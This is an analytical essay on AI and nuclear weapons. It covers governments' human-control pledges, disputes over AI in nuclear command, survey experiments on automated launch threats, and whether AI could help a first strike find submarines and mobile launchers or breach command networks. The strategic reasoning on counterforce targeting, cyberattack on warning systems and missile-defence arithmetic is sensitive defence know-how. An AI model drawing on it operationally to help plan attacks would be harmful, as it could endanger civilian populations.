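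In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act that would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee left out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. The draft had not become law by early December 2026.

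The Trump administration kept the principle of human control in its May 2026 report but changed the wording slightly. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the Biden administration had promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The Trump administration promised one "in all cases" but did not refer to individual actions. A government could read this as requiring one person somewhere in the process. The change may also mean nothing, since neither administration explained which actions it considered critical.

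Seven of the nine nuclear states have now endorsed human control in some form, and the Arms Control Association lists no statement by Israel or North Korea. The seven statements vary in firmness. Russia reported in 2026 that human judgement plays a "decisive role" in its nuclear forces, but it opposes writing terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because they have no clear legal definition. Pakistan supports the principle and urges others to endorse it. Britain promised political control of its weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which still allows extensive use of AI in those systems.

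International efforts have added little. A draft of the American political declaration on military AI included a nuclear clause, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution urging nuclear states to publish policies that keep AI in their command systems under human control and bar it from initiating a decision to use nuclear weapons.

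### What a human decision leaves open

The phrase "human in the loop" comes from debates about weapons that select their own targets. The Pentagon's 2012 definition requires a person to choose and authorise each target, whereas a person "on the loop" can only step in to stop the machine. The distinction is reasonably clear for a weapon but much less so for a stream of intelligence, where a person might read every report or only the summary at the end. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) finds little clarity about what governments mean by either phrase, or by "human control".

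In a crisis, sensors and analysts might produce 200 reports. Software might pass ten of them to the president's staff, rank three possible responses and estimate that six minutes remain to choose. If the president then decided freely, this process would satisfy the Biden–Xi understanding, despite the software's influence over the evidence, options and deadline. It might still break the 2022 promise, depending on whether choosing the ten reports counts as a critical action and whether anyone checked the other 190.

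Singer replies that political leaders would never blindly follow an AI's advice against their own judgement. But in this example the president forms that judgement from material the software selected. A very confident leader may even be more exposed, because they are less inclined to ask what is missing. As Shanahan warned, leaders may not know that AI was involved, and automation bias could discourage their staff from checking.

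Kimball particularly worries about menus of options that leave out more creative responses. Human staffs also leave things out, and a well-designed program could add choices they had missed. However, a president can ask a general why an option is absent and may learn something from the answer. Software can produce an explanation too, but nobody could check in six minutes whether it was the real reason.

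Singer could accept most of this, since he also expects AI to distort what leaders believe. He disagrees with the critics mainly about the remedy. He would rather educate leaders, improve defences and limit hypersonic weapons than extend promises about nuclear command. The critics are right that his remedies would not help in the example, because even a well-informed president could not review 190 missing reports in six minutes.

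### Whether AI is already in nuclear systems

Singer writes that armed forces are spending billions on AI, "but not on integrating it into nuclear decisions". Three months later, Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative wrote that AI was already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise. Much of the apparent contradiction arises because Singer is referring to nuclear decisions and Williams to the broader nuclear enterprise.

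Shanahan explains that American doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making the decision and directing the forces to carry it out. Singer's argument is almost entirely about the last two. Williams also considers intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support, which belong mostly to monitoring and planning or lie outside formal nuclear command. Both could be right if AI helps assess an opponent's forces and a person still decides whether to attack them.

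Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* uses a wider definition that also includes the weapons and their delivery vehicles. By that definition, Avangard is an example of AI in a nuclear system, because it can carry a nuclear warhead and Singer himself describes its controls as AI-enabled.

They also disagree about whether AI now helps to prepare nuclear decisions. American commanders' statements favour Williams. Kimball reports that Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it to interpret large amounts of data. In August, Correll listed AI integration among the Pentagon's modernisation efforts, alongside new command systems, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*.

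Given these statements, it is hard to argue that AI is absent from the work surrounding nuclear decisions. But they do not identify a nuclear task that AI performs, and Strategic Command also has non-nuclear duties. Williams draws her examples of AI in use from the conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran, and refers to its "potential role" in nuclear operations. Scharre and Depp report that nuclear AI was a low priority at the Pentagon, which also gives Singer some support. On the public evidence, he is probably right about launch but too sweeping about everything before it. A list of the programs that nuclear planners and warning officers use would settle most of the remaining dispute, but no government has published one.

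### How to test human control

The Arms Control Association's call for operational safeguards matters because inspectors cannot verify whether a country is following a general principle. FAS's *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) describes a June 2025 workshop whose participants knew of no process or set of measures for judging proposals to add AI to nuclear command.

Some safeguards would be fairly easy to check from inside a government. Kimball proposes that AI used for early warning have no physical connection to launch systems, and an engineer with access could verify this. He would also forbid software from selecting targets for nuclear war plans or revising them during a war. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. An auditor could compare the disclosures with computer records, but might miss an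 analyst's informal use of a chatbot.

The information that reaches leaders is harder to protect. SIPRI's *Advancing Governance at the Nexus* (2025) suggests that governments should discuss exactly how much human control they require and set clear red lines. For the president in the earlier example, they might require that staff can open all 200 reports, that the display shows which ones the software left out, and that someone independent of the software's analysis has reviewed the result. Officials could test these safeguards in exercises by planting a decisive report among the discarded ones and seeing whether anyone finds it before the deadline. If nobody does, the people involved don't have much control, even though they are in the loop.

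An article in War on the Rocks proposes a numerical limit on the probability of an accidental nuclear launch. This has the advantage of judging a system by its risk, whether or not a person is involved. But a state cannot show from experience that it meets a strict limit. If the chance is the same each year, 80 years without an accidental launch show only that the chance is below about 4 per cent a year, with 95 per cent confidence. Engineers would have to calculate any lower figure from the failure rates of individual parts, and the result could be badly wrong if several parts failed for the same reason.

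Williams recommends independent fail-safe reviews, in which experts periodically check nuclear systems for ways that weapons could be used by accident, by mistake or without authorisation. She wants these reviews to cover AI, including systems that no longer behave as their designers intended. A government could begin a review without a treaty, but its rivals would have to take the findings on trust unless it let outsiders see some of the evidence. Kimball's answer is for governments to report regularly to a standing international group of experts. These reports would at least show whether governments mean the same thing by human control.

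## The case that automated launch makes nuclear threats more credible

Singer dismisses machine launch mainly on the grounds that no leader would want to give up the decision to use nuclear weapons. But a leader trying to frighten an opponent might gain by giving up that decision, or by appearing to. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested this idea in experiments.

### Why nuclear threats are hard to believe

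Suppose a nuclear state invades a neighbour and threatens to use nuclear weapons if the neighbour's allies intervene. If those allies have a second-strike capability, carrying out the threat could provoke nuclear retaliation. The invading state's leaders would do better to back down if the allies intervened, and the allies can work this out, so the threat looks like a bluff.

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1960s book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling argued that a threat to defend one's own country is believable almost without being stated, while a threat to risk destruction for another country has to be made believable. Nobody doubted that American troops would defend California, but he had heard French people doubt that American missiles would strike Russia if it attacked France.

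Scholars disagree about how far leaders can solve this problem. As Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) recount in *Delegating Destruction*, the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for more than self-defence. Sceptics point to the Kargil War of 1999, when Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result, but India fought back. Compellence, or using a threat to make an opponent change what it is doing, is generally harder than deterring a new act, because everyone can see the opponent give in.

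### Tying one's own hands

Schelling's answer was to leave the leader with little choice. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has to expect a fight whatever the army would prefer. More generally, if both sides want to avoid a collision, the advantage often goes to the one that leaves the other with the "last clear chance" to stop, a term Schelling borrowed from law.

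Cold War leaders tried to make their nuclear threats more credible by saying that their response would be automatic. In 1959 Khrushchev warned the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the United States sent tanks to defend Berlin, "Our rockets will fly automatically." In October 1962 President Kennedy announced that any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western hemisphere would require a "full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union, although his administration's policy was to keep its responses proportionate. Some French commentators went further, proposing to place France's nuclear force legally beyond civilian control.

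A leader who says rockets will launch automatically can still choose not to launch them. Schelling recognized this weakness and thought Soviet leaders would expect Washington to reconsider at the last moment and give them "one more chance".

Brinkmanship avoids part of the difficulty because it does not require certainty that the threat will be carried out. It means coercing an opponent by deliberately raising a shared risk of nuclear war. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". A leader who would never choose nuclear war can still make it more likely by putting forces on high alert or letting local commanders decide when to fire.

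A simple calculation shows what such a threat has to achieve. Suppose one government orders another to stay out of a war. Let *D* be the chance of a nuclear strike if the second government defies the order and *O* the chance if it obeys. Let *W* be the harm a strike would do and *C* the harm of giving in. If we ignore the other costs of fighting, the second government should give in when:

(*D* − *O*) × *W* > *C*

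If giving in is a fifth as bad as a nuclear strike, the gap between *D* and *O* has to exceed 20 percentage points for the government to obey. Facing a human leader who would probably back off, the government might put *D* at 10 per cent and *O* at 1 per cent, and defy the order. A machine that would launch without human approval might raise *D* to 40 per cent, which would be enough to make the government obey. But if the machine were so unreliable that *O* also rose to 25 per cent, obeying would reduce the risk by only 15 points, and the government should defy the order.

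The usual ways of raising *D* leave a person to fire the weapon, and that person may refuse. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a computer removes this obstacle because it will not factor in the consequences of retaliation unless it is programmed to. They quote Dan Reiter, who calls computer launch "perhaps the most extreme form of tying hands" and whose book stresses how hard leaders work to keep their options open. The threat works only if the adversary knows about the machine, and the Soviet officials who discussed a fully automatic Perimeter meant to tell the adversary about it.

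### An American "dead hand"

The best-known proposal for automated launch, Lowther and McGiffin's *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), had a different purpose, which was to preserve America's ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack on the United States. Few people doubt that an American president would want to retaliate in that case, but Lowther and McGiffin feared that the president would not have time.

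Lowther and McGiffin argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles could leave the president six minutes or less to decide, and might also destroy parts of the command system before it could respond. They proposed that the president choose responses in advance. An AI system would then detect an attack, select the approved response that fit it and direct forces to carry it out. They noted that this would go well beyond Perimeter, because the system would act on its own assessment of the incoming attack.

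Lowther and McGiffin presented automated launch as one of four options. The United States could instead build forces better able to survive a first strike, for example by putting land-based missiles on trucks and trains. It could plan to attack first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could station missiles close to its rivals so that they faced the same shortage of time, in the hope of pushing them into arms control. Lowther and McGiffin wrote that they mainly wanted to make Americans face the problem, not to win support for one option. The press was less cautious, and Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summed up the proposal as giving AI control over the launch button.

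O'Brien (2019) replied directly to the proposal in *Whither Skynet?*, arguing that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue". Depp and Scharre later objected in War on the Rocks that automated systems often lack the understanding of context that let Petrov recognise a false alarm. This objection is particularly damaging to the proposal because a system built to save time would have no person in Petrov's role.

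Lowther and McGiffin admit that a machine can learn Go by playing it repeatedly but cannot learn nuclear war that way. A system able to judge new situations might solve the time problem they describe, but it would therefore be much harder to build than one with a narrow task. They consider AI best suited to helping humans detect an attack and match it to a planned option, which is more feasible but would relieve the time pressure only "to a small degree" and so leave the problem unsolved.

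Their first option looks better because a country with a secure second-strike capability can wait to find out whether the attack is real. As they point out, it would still have to accept the losses from a first strike, but automated retaliation would not prevent those losses either. The participants in ChinaTalk's podcast discussion *Nukes and AI* also considered why the United States does not need an automated chain of command while Russia does. The contrast fits Horowitz's theory that insecure states have more reason to automate.

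### The Estonia experiments

Schwartz and Horowitz studied a more aggressive use of automation. They set their experiments in a hypothetical 2030 in which the war in Ukraine has ended, Vladimir Putin is still in power, and Russia has invaded Estonia. Estonia belongs to NATO, whose members have promised to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. The researchers preregistered the experiments, recording their predictions before collecting the data.

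They compared three threats. In the ambiguous version, Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia and said Russian sensors could detect such an attack. In the explicit version, he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of an attack, and said he would make the final decision himself. In the automated version, he made the same threat, but Russian AI would launch the weapon once early-warning systems detected the attack. In the scenario, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order and, in the automated version, that the system was on.

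The researchers recruited 800 members of the British public for Study 1 in September 2023. All of them read the ambiguous version and answered questions about it. About half then read the explicit version with human control, and the rest read the explicit version with automation.

Explicit threats of either kind had a large effect. The share of respondents who thought nuclear use more likely than not if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 to 56 per cent, and support for crossing it fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Some of this change may come from the study's design, because everyone read the ambiguous version first and could see what the researchers had altered. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research suggesting that such effects are usually small.

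The comparison between human and automated threats is more reliable because respondents were randomly assigned to read one or the other. Automation raised respondents' average estimate of the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by 12.3 percentage points. It also nearly doubled strong opposition to crossing the line, from 10.9 to 20 per cent. But between 42 and 47 per cent of respondents still supported military action that would cross it.

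In Study 2, Schwartz and Horowitz put the question to about 1,060 other members of the public in February 2024. They worried that they had made the contrast too stark by stating that a computer, not Putin, would have the final say, so they removed that sentence and the matching one about Putin's control. Automation still made the threat more believable. Respondents were also somewhat less willing to cross the line, but the difference was small enough to have arisen by chance.

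In October 2024 the polling company YouGov put the scenario to 117 members of the British Parliament for Study 3, using the milder wording. Because there were so few participants, the researchers showed every MP all three threats, varying the order of the last two. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 34 per cent after the ambiguous threat and about 39 per cent after each of the other two. Automation did not significantly change these estimates, but it lowered the MPs' support for crossing the line by about nine points.

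| Effect of automation, compared with an explicit threat under human control | Study 1: 800 members of the public | Study 2: about 1,060 members of the public | Study 3: 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change |
| Support for crossing the line | Down | No significant change | Down about 9 points |
| Estimated chance of a mistaken launch | Up more than 13 points | Up | No significant change |

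Threatening also has drawbacks, but most of those that Schwartz and Horowitz found came from making the threat explicit rather than from automating it. Compared with the ambiguous threat, explicit threats made respondents in Study 1 see Russia as more dangerous, increased support for significantly higher defence spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. Automation did not significantly add to any of these effects. The researchers had expected it to, and suggest that an explicit nuclear threat had already alarmed people so much that automation could add little. A leader who has already decided to make an explicit threat would therefore provoke little extra backlash by automating it, at least among the British public.

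### Why the respondents gave way

The MPs' results are the most relevant to policy and the hardest to explain. If automated threats work because they are more credible, the MPs should have believed them more, but they did not. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. Or the MPs may have thought that an unprecedented machine threat would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. The experiments did not test either explanation, and neither quite matches Schelling's logic. An MP who wants an excuse, for example, does not need to believe that Putin is unable to call off the launch.

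Nine per cent of 117 is about ten MPs, and the size of the effect also depends on how it is measured. On the seven-point scale that the MPs used, moving from the ambiguous threat to the explicit one under human control increased opposition by 0.39 points, and automation added only 0.18. The share of MPs who supported crossing the line fell by 13.3 percentage points between the ambiguous and automated threats, and automation accounts for roughly two-thirds of that drop.

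In Study 1, automation raised respondents' estimates of the chance of nuclear use by 12.3 points if NATO crossed the line, but it also raised their estimates of the chance of a mistaken launch by more than 13 points if NATO did not. Because *D* and *O* in the earlier calculation rose by about the same amount, a respondent who reasoned strictly from those estimates would have had no more reason to give in to an automated threat than to one that left the launch decision to Putin.

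Opposition to crossing the line rose anyway. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident may encourage a target to back down. This makes sense if people assume that Russia would turn the system off once NATO backed down, or that fighting would make a mistake more likely. Frightened people may also become cautious without comparing the two risks. The perceived credibility of the threat accounted for only a little over a quarter of automation's effect on willingness to cross the line, so these explanations could account for much of the rest.

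Real leaders would also have to consider the risk to themselves of an accidental launch, which would exist even if NATO did everything they asked. If an automated system takes 1,000 readings a day and gives one false alarm per million readings, the chance of launching by mistake during a 30-day crisis is about 3 per cent. With one false alarm per 10,000 readings, it is about 95 per cent.

### Bluffs and secret overrides

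Schwartz and Horowitz told every respondent who read about the automated threat that Western intelligence had confirmed it, because they wanted to compare both kinds of threat in a strong form. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), they acknowledge that a real government would find it extremely difficult to verify an automated launch system. States are unlikely to hand over the source code, which might show an enemy how to defeat the system. If automated threats work, states also have a reason to claim systems they do not have.

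Schwartz and Horowitz list several ways a leader might still be believed. He could test the system in public, stake his reputation by announcing that it is on, or send private warnings. Spies and intercepted messages might support the claim. Foreign governments may also find the claim more plausible if he is losing a war or is known to distrust his own officers.

Tests, a record of honest threats and access to source code would not settle whether a threat of automated launch is real. A test shows that a machine can launch a missile, but not that the machine is on today or that nobody can stop it. Schwartz and Horowitz think that honest threats would make later ones more believable, but an opponent who gives in never finds out whether the machine was real. Even with the source code, an inspector could not be sure that the same program was running in the command centre or that there was no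 off switch somewhere else.

A sensible leader would want an override, because he gains most if his opponent thinks the launch can't be stopped when he can still cancel it in secret. His opponent can guess this, so the problem of Schelling's "one more chance" returns. The leader also needs a way to turn the machine off after his opponent gives in, and the same switch would work just after his opponent intervened, if someone reached it in time. The same features that make an automated system less likely to start a war by mistake also make the threat less believable.

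Schwartz and Horowitz reply that the opponent need not be certain. They think their results suggest that a reasonable chance the system exists might be enough to make governments consider backing down. The argument is plausible, but the experiments cannot support it directly because they never varied how certain respondents were. If the effect shrinks in proportion to the doubt, someone who thinks there is a one-in-four chance the system is on would raise their estimate of nuclear use by about 3 points instead of 12. Study 2 offers a little support on overrides, because respondents still found the automated threat more believable when they were no longer told that the computer would have the final say.

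In practice, the most likely cases are therefore that a state falsely claims to have automated launch, or that it automates launch but keeps a hidden override. In both cases a human keeps the decision, as Singer expects. Both are still dangerous, because an opponent might respond to an automated system that does not exist, and a real system could fire before anyone used the override.

### What automated threats would mean for coercion and first strikes

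The experiments offer some evidence that automation could help an aggressor keep others out of a war. Schwartz and Horowitz call the changes they found, of nine to 13 points, "meaningful but modest", and think most leaders are unlikely to automate launch. In their view, the temptation would be greatest for a leader who feared decapitation, expected a rapid conventional defeat or was already losing.

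It is less clear whether automation would help with compellence. The Estonian case can be read as deterring NATO from a new attack or as compelling it to abandon a promise. In practice it resembles deterrence, because the machine waits for something that sensors can detect. A threat to launch unless an army withdraws by Friday would be much harder to automate. The machine would have to fire when nothing happened, and either its sensors or a person would have to determine whether the army had withdrawn far enough. If a person made that judgement, the leader could again choose whether to launch.

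How automated launch affects fears of a first strike depends on what triggers the launch. A system that retaliates only after nuclear explosions, as Perimeter was meant to, can make its owner less afraid of waiting and an opponent less hopeful that killing the leadership would prevent retaliation. Lowther and McGiffin's system would also retaliate, but it would act on warning of an attack, so a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

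A system that answers conventional strikes with nuclear weapons, as in the Estonian scenario, is even more dangerous. An opponent who thinks it may fire by mistake cannot rely on obedience to keep him safe, and may want to disable its sensors or launchers first. Its owner would foresee this and might program it to treat interference as an attack. Each side would then have a reason to act early, which is the reciprocal fear Schelling described. The experiments cannot show how strong this pressure would be, because respondents considered only whether Britain should join attacks on Russian forces in Estonia, not whether it should strike the launch system first.

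Schelling's strategy works by leaving the opponent the last clear chance to stop. If both sides committed in advance to automated launch, neither would have that chance, and the strategy would no longer work.

Schwartz and Horowitz recommend stronger second-strike forces, sanctions announced in advance against any state that automates launch, and a binding international ban written into each country's own laws. Stronger forces would reduce the defensive reasons for automation, but they would do less to stop an aggressor who wants leverage. Because the computer would not take retaliation into account, the threat of it can deter only the leader who is deciding whether to turn the computer on, so NATO would need to make its response clear before then. Schwartz and Horowitz also want the alliance to use war games to work out how it would respond to an automated threat, and they think the best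 response will depend on how credible the threat is and how much the threatened territory matters.

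## Whether AI could end a state's ability to retaliate

A state that can retaliate after a nuclear attack has time to question whether an alarm is real and little reason to automate its launch orders. Most of the reassuring arguments about AI depend on states keeping that ability, and some analysts think AI could take it away. An attacker might use AI to find a rival's hidden weapons, cut the links between its leaders and their forces, or shoot down the missiles that survive the first strike.

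### The counterforce argument

The claim predates today's AI. Lieber and Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better computers and sensors were weakening the protection that hardened silos and concealment give nuclear weapons. According to the Belfer Center's summary of the article, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. Attackers can also now aim three or more missile warheads at one silo. Planners used to stop at two, because one warhead's explosion could wreck the next on its way in.

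Greater accuracy also allows smaller weapons. As Press (2023) explains in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a warhead that lands twice as close to a silo can do the same damage with an eighth of the explosive power. It can also explode high enough to cause little or no fallout, which might make a first strike easier for a leader to contemplate.

None of this needs much AI, because silos do not move and rivals know where they are. AI matters more for weapons that survive by hiding, and here Lieber and Press had weaker evidence. They analysed how well sensors could cover North Korea's roads but conceded in a footnote, as Ludvik (2017) points out in *Article Review 88*, that the results do not carry over to countries as large as Russia or China. Their evidence on submarines came from the Cold War because current data are secret. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas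 objected in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid reason to think American missile submarines were vulnerable.

Two arguments from 2026 deal with AI directly and reach different conclusions. In a March interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said that second-strike forces would probably survive, but with a costly and dangerous arms race. In June, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argued that a country well ahead in AI might be able to carry out a disarming strike by the mid-2030s. Pimpale thinks cost, rather than physics, has kept such strikes out of reach, and that AI could make satellites, drones and interceptors about ten times cheaper to develop and build.

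Pimpale's own evidence supports a smaller saving. Research, administration and sales make up between 49 and 69 per cent of spending at the two launch companies whose accounts he examines. If AI did all of that work for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, AI would also have to cut the remaining costs, which include manufacturing and parts, by about two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale thinks parts could become much cheaper too. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. He may be right, but his forecast then depends on changes in factories and supply chains as well as in AI.

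### Launchers on land

To destroy a truck-mounted missile launcher, an attacker has to see it, recognise it, track it, send its position to a weapon and hit it before it leaves. Cloud or darkness blocks satellite cameras' view of the ground about 70 per cent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, conclude that persistent surveillance would need radar.

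Radar satellites used to be too expensive for persistent surveillance. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that 88 large ones could image a given area 75 per cent of the time, and that each additional satellite would cost about $1 billion. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million, but each surveys only about a hundredth of the area that a large one does, so the same money buys at most about twice the coverage, ignoring inflation. Fetter and Sankaran nonetheless think that hundreds or thousands of small satellites could watch the Earth's surface persistently. A fleet of that size is possible, since SpaceX had more than 5,800 working communication satellites in orbit by April 2024.

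Recognising a launcher is the step that suits AI best. American satellites and aircraft probably collect more data than analysts can review, Winter-Levy says, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives developers pictures to train on. But accuracy can fall sharply in unfamiliar conditions. Fetter and Sankaran describe an experimental US Air Force program for recognising missiles that did well on images taken at an oblique angle. When testers gave it data from almost directly overhead, its accuracy was about 25 per cent, although the program estimated it at 90 per cent.

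Ordinary traffic also makes mobile launchers harder to identify. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose launcher looked exactly like a common goods truck. Suppose 100 such launchers drive among 300,000 real trucks, and the software wrongly flags one real truck in 1,000. Even if it finds every launcher, it will also flag 300 real trucks, and the attacker will have to check them or use weapons on them.

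Launchers can also move while the attacker's missiles are in flight. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and by then a launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of where it started. If one warhead destroys launchers within 3 kilometres, the attacker would need about 100 warheads to cover that circle. A missile from a nearby submarine might arrive in ten minutes, which would reduce the number to about 11. Roads and terrain would narrow the search further. A satellite could also track the launcher during the flight, but the missile would need to receive a new aim point in flight. Press notes that American nuclear weapons generally take no outside guidance because an enemy might corrupt the signal. The defender could also respond easily by driving launchers faster, since doubling their speed quadruples the area they can reach.

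Other countermeasures are just as simple. Crews can hide launchers under netting, in tunnels or beneath bridges, and move them when satellites are out of view. MacDonald (2023) argues in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* that most scholars underestimate the survivability of mobile missiles because they assume that crews operate them badly. The MIT thesis *Hide and Seek* similarly concludes that cheap or existing countermeasures can defeat space-based radar. AI could also help by generating false radio traffic for hundreds of decoy transmitters.

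Press replies that AI will improve as developers train it on more data. But a state need not reveal its best countermeasures before a war, so the attacker's software may not have been trained on them. The software may also be easy to fool. Fetter and Sankaran cite experiments in which researchers built deceptive images that misled a program whose workings they could not see, and a 2020 study that defeated 13 proposed defences against such deception. The study also found that no known method of deception works against every defence, so neither side can be sure whether the attacker's software will work.

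All of this assumes that the launchers are moving. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale points out that Russia and China keep theirs in garrisons in peacetime, at locations an attacker can know in advance. A surprise attack would then need very little tracking on land. This is the strongest part of his case, although it requires a government to start a nuclear war without the pressure of a crisis. Retaliation would also depend much more on the few submarines at sea.

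### Submarines at sea

An attacker has to detect each submarine in a noisy ocean, follow it for weeks, and destroy it at the same moment as all the others. Seawater blocks most radio waves and radar, so navies rely mainly on sound, and modern submarines are very quiet. Winter-Levy says nuclear-powered submarines sometimes collide underwater because neither crew has heard the other.

AI could help an attacker by combining weak signals that analysts would miss when looking at each one separately. An algorithm might compare sonar recordings with small disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field, radar images of the surface and intercepted messages. The attacker would still need at least one sensor close enough to pick up a signal.

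Pimpale relies heavily on satellites to find submarines. He cites research showing that radar can sometimes detect the wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a satellite might detect only if its operators already knew where to look. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres produces no detectable waves. Missile submarines on patrol have strong reasons to move slowly and stay deep, so the wake method seems least useful against the most careful crews. Pimpale also proposes satellite lasers, which he says could detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. He accepts, however, that satellites would give only temporary sightings and that underwater drones would have to track the submarines continuously.

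Most of these drones have too little power to stay at sea for long. They also have trouble reporting what they find, because radio barely passes through seawater. A drone can surface to transmit, which interrupts the chase, or send a message by sound, which the submarine's crew might hear. If the drone loses contact with a submarine moving at 5 knots, after 24 hours the submarine could be anywhere in a circle of about 155,000 square kilometres, an area larger than England. Better AI might steer the drone more skilfully, but the drone would still have the same battery unless AI also helped engineers design a larger one.

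Defenders can jam signals, remove sensors from the seabed or mislead them by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russian and Chinese submarines generally operate closer to home, where their navies can protect them. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike weapons for at least 20 years.

The Cold War is a reason not to treat that as a guarantee. According to the Belfer Center's summary, the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open Atlantic. Winter-Levy cites Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, who think Soviet commanders were slow to adapt. He adds that the United States still never came close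 to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal at once. A submarine force can therefore be vulnerable for years without its owner realising, even if the vulnerability does not last.

### Command networks

An attacker who cannot find the weapons might try to stop the order to fire them. AI would not help against some of the physical targets. Lalwani says some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon, so knowing exactly where they are makes little difference.

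Cyberattack is a more plausible route, and Winter-Levy considers it the hardest to assess. The attacker would have to break into a well-guarded network, remain undetected, perhaps for years, and then disable enough of it at the right moment. AI has become good at finding software flaws, and Pimpale cites Anthropic's Mythos model as evidence. But he doubts that an attacker could take over a warning system, and expects confusion, delay or lost confidence instead. A delay could still help the attacker if it kept missiles in their silos for ten more minutes.

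The attacker's main difficulty is that it cannot rehearse the attack. Testing malicious code on the victim's network could reveal the code, and the victim might take the test for the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker could use a replica, but an accurate one requires detailed knowledge of a very secret system. The victim can also use AI to find and repair the flaws the attacker would exploit. Fetter and Sankaran expect states to replace a few large military satellites with hundreds of small ones, which would make communication and early warning harder to cut off.

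Even a completely successful attack on a state's command network might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that the commander opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed, and it may contain an order to fire. The Soviet Perimeter system served a similar purpose. These arrangements make attacking the command network less attractive, but they also move authority over nuclear weapons further from political leaders.

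### Missile defence

An attacker would not need a perfect first strike if it could shoot down the missiles that survived. Its missile defence would have to detect each launch, predict the path of an object travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys and guide an interceptor to the target, all in less than half an hour.

Telling warheads from decoys is probably the weakest part of missile defense. Decoys imitate the heat and radar signature of a warhead and cost much less than an interceptor. Machine learning might find subtle differences between them, but it would need reliable data about the rival's decoys. The rival can keep that data secret, or put misleading objects on its test flights so that observers train their software on the wrong patterns.

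Pimpale writes that the United States has 44 interceptors against intercontinental missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at every warhead and the interceptors failed independently, it would have about a 96 per cent chance of stopping each warhead. It would run out of interceptors after 11 warheads, and the chance that at least one of those 11 got through would be 37 per cent.

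He proposes a much larger system, with thousands of interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit, and argues that AI would make it affordable. In his example, the cost of an interceptor falls from $10 million to $100,000, while the missile it targets still costs $1 million. Elsewhere he predicts only a tenfold saving, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million. At today's accuracy, the defence would have to fire four interceptors at each warhead, spending $4 million against each $1 million missile, even if the missile carried one warhead and no decoys. AI would therefore have to improve accuracy as well as lower costs.

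A rival could also go around the defence. Winter-Levy mentions Poseidon, the Russian nuclear torpedo, and smuggling a weapon into the target country before a war. These methods are slow or risky, but a state that no longer trusted its missiles would have good reason to develop them.

### How many weapons would survive

An attacker has to succeed on all of these tasks at nearly the same time. On land, if each of the five steps from seeing a launcher to hitting it works 99 per cent of the time, the attacker destroys a given launcher with a probability of about 95 per cent. If there are *n* launchers and the attacker destroys each one independently with probability *p*, then:

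Expected survivors = *n*(1 − *p*)

Chance that none survives = *pⁿ*

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Expected survivors out of 100 | Chance that none of 100 survives | Chance that none of 200 survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | less than 0.01% |
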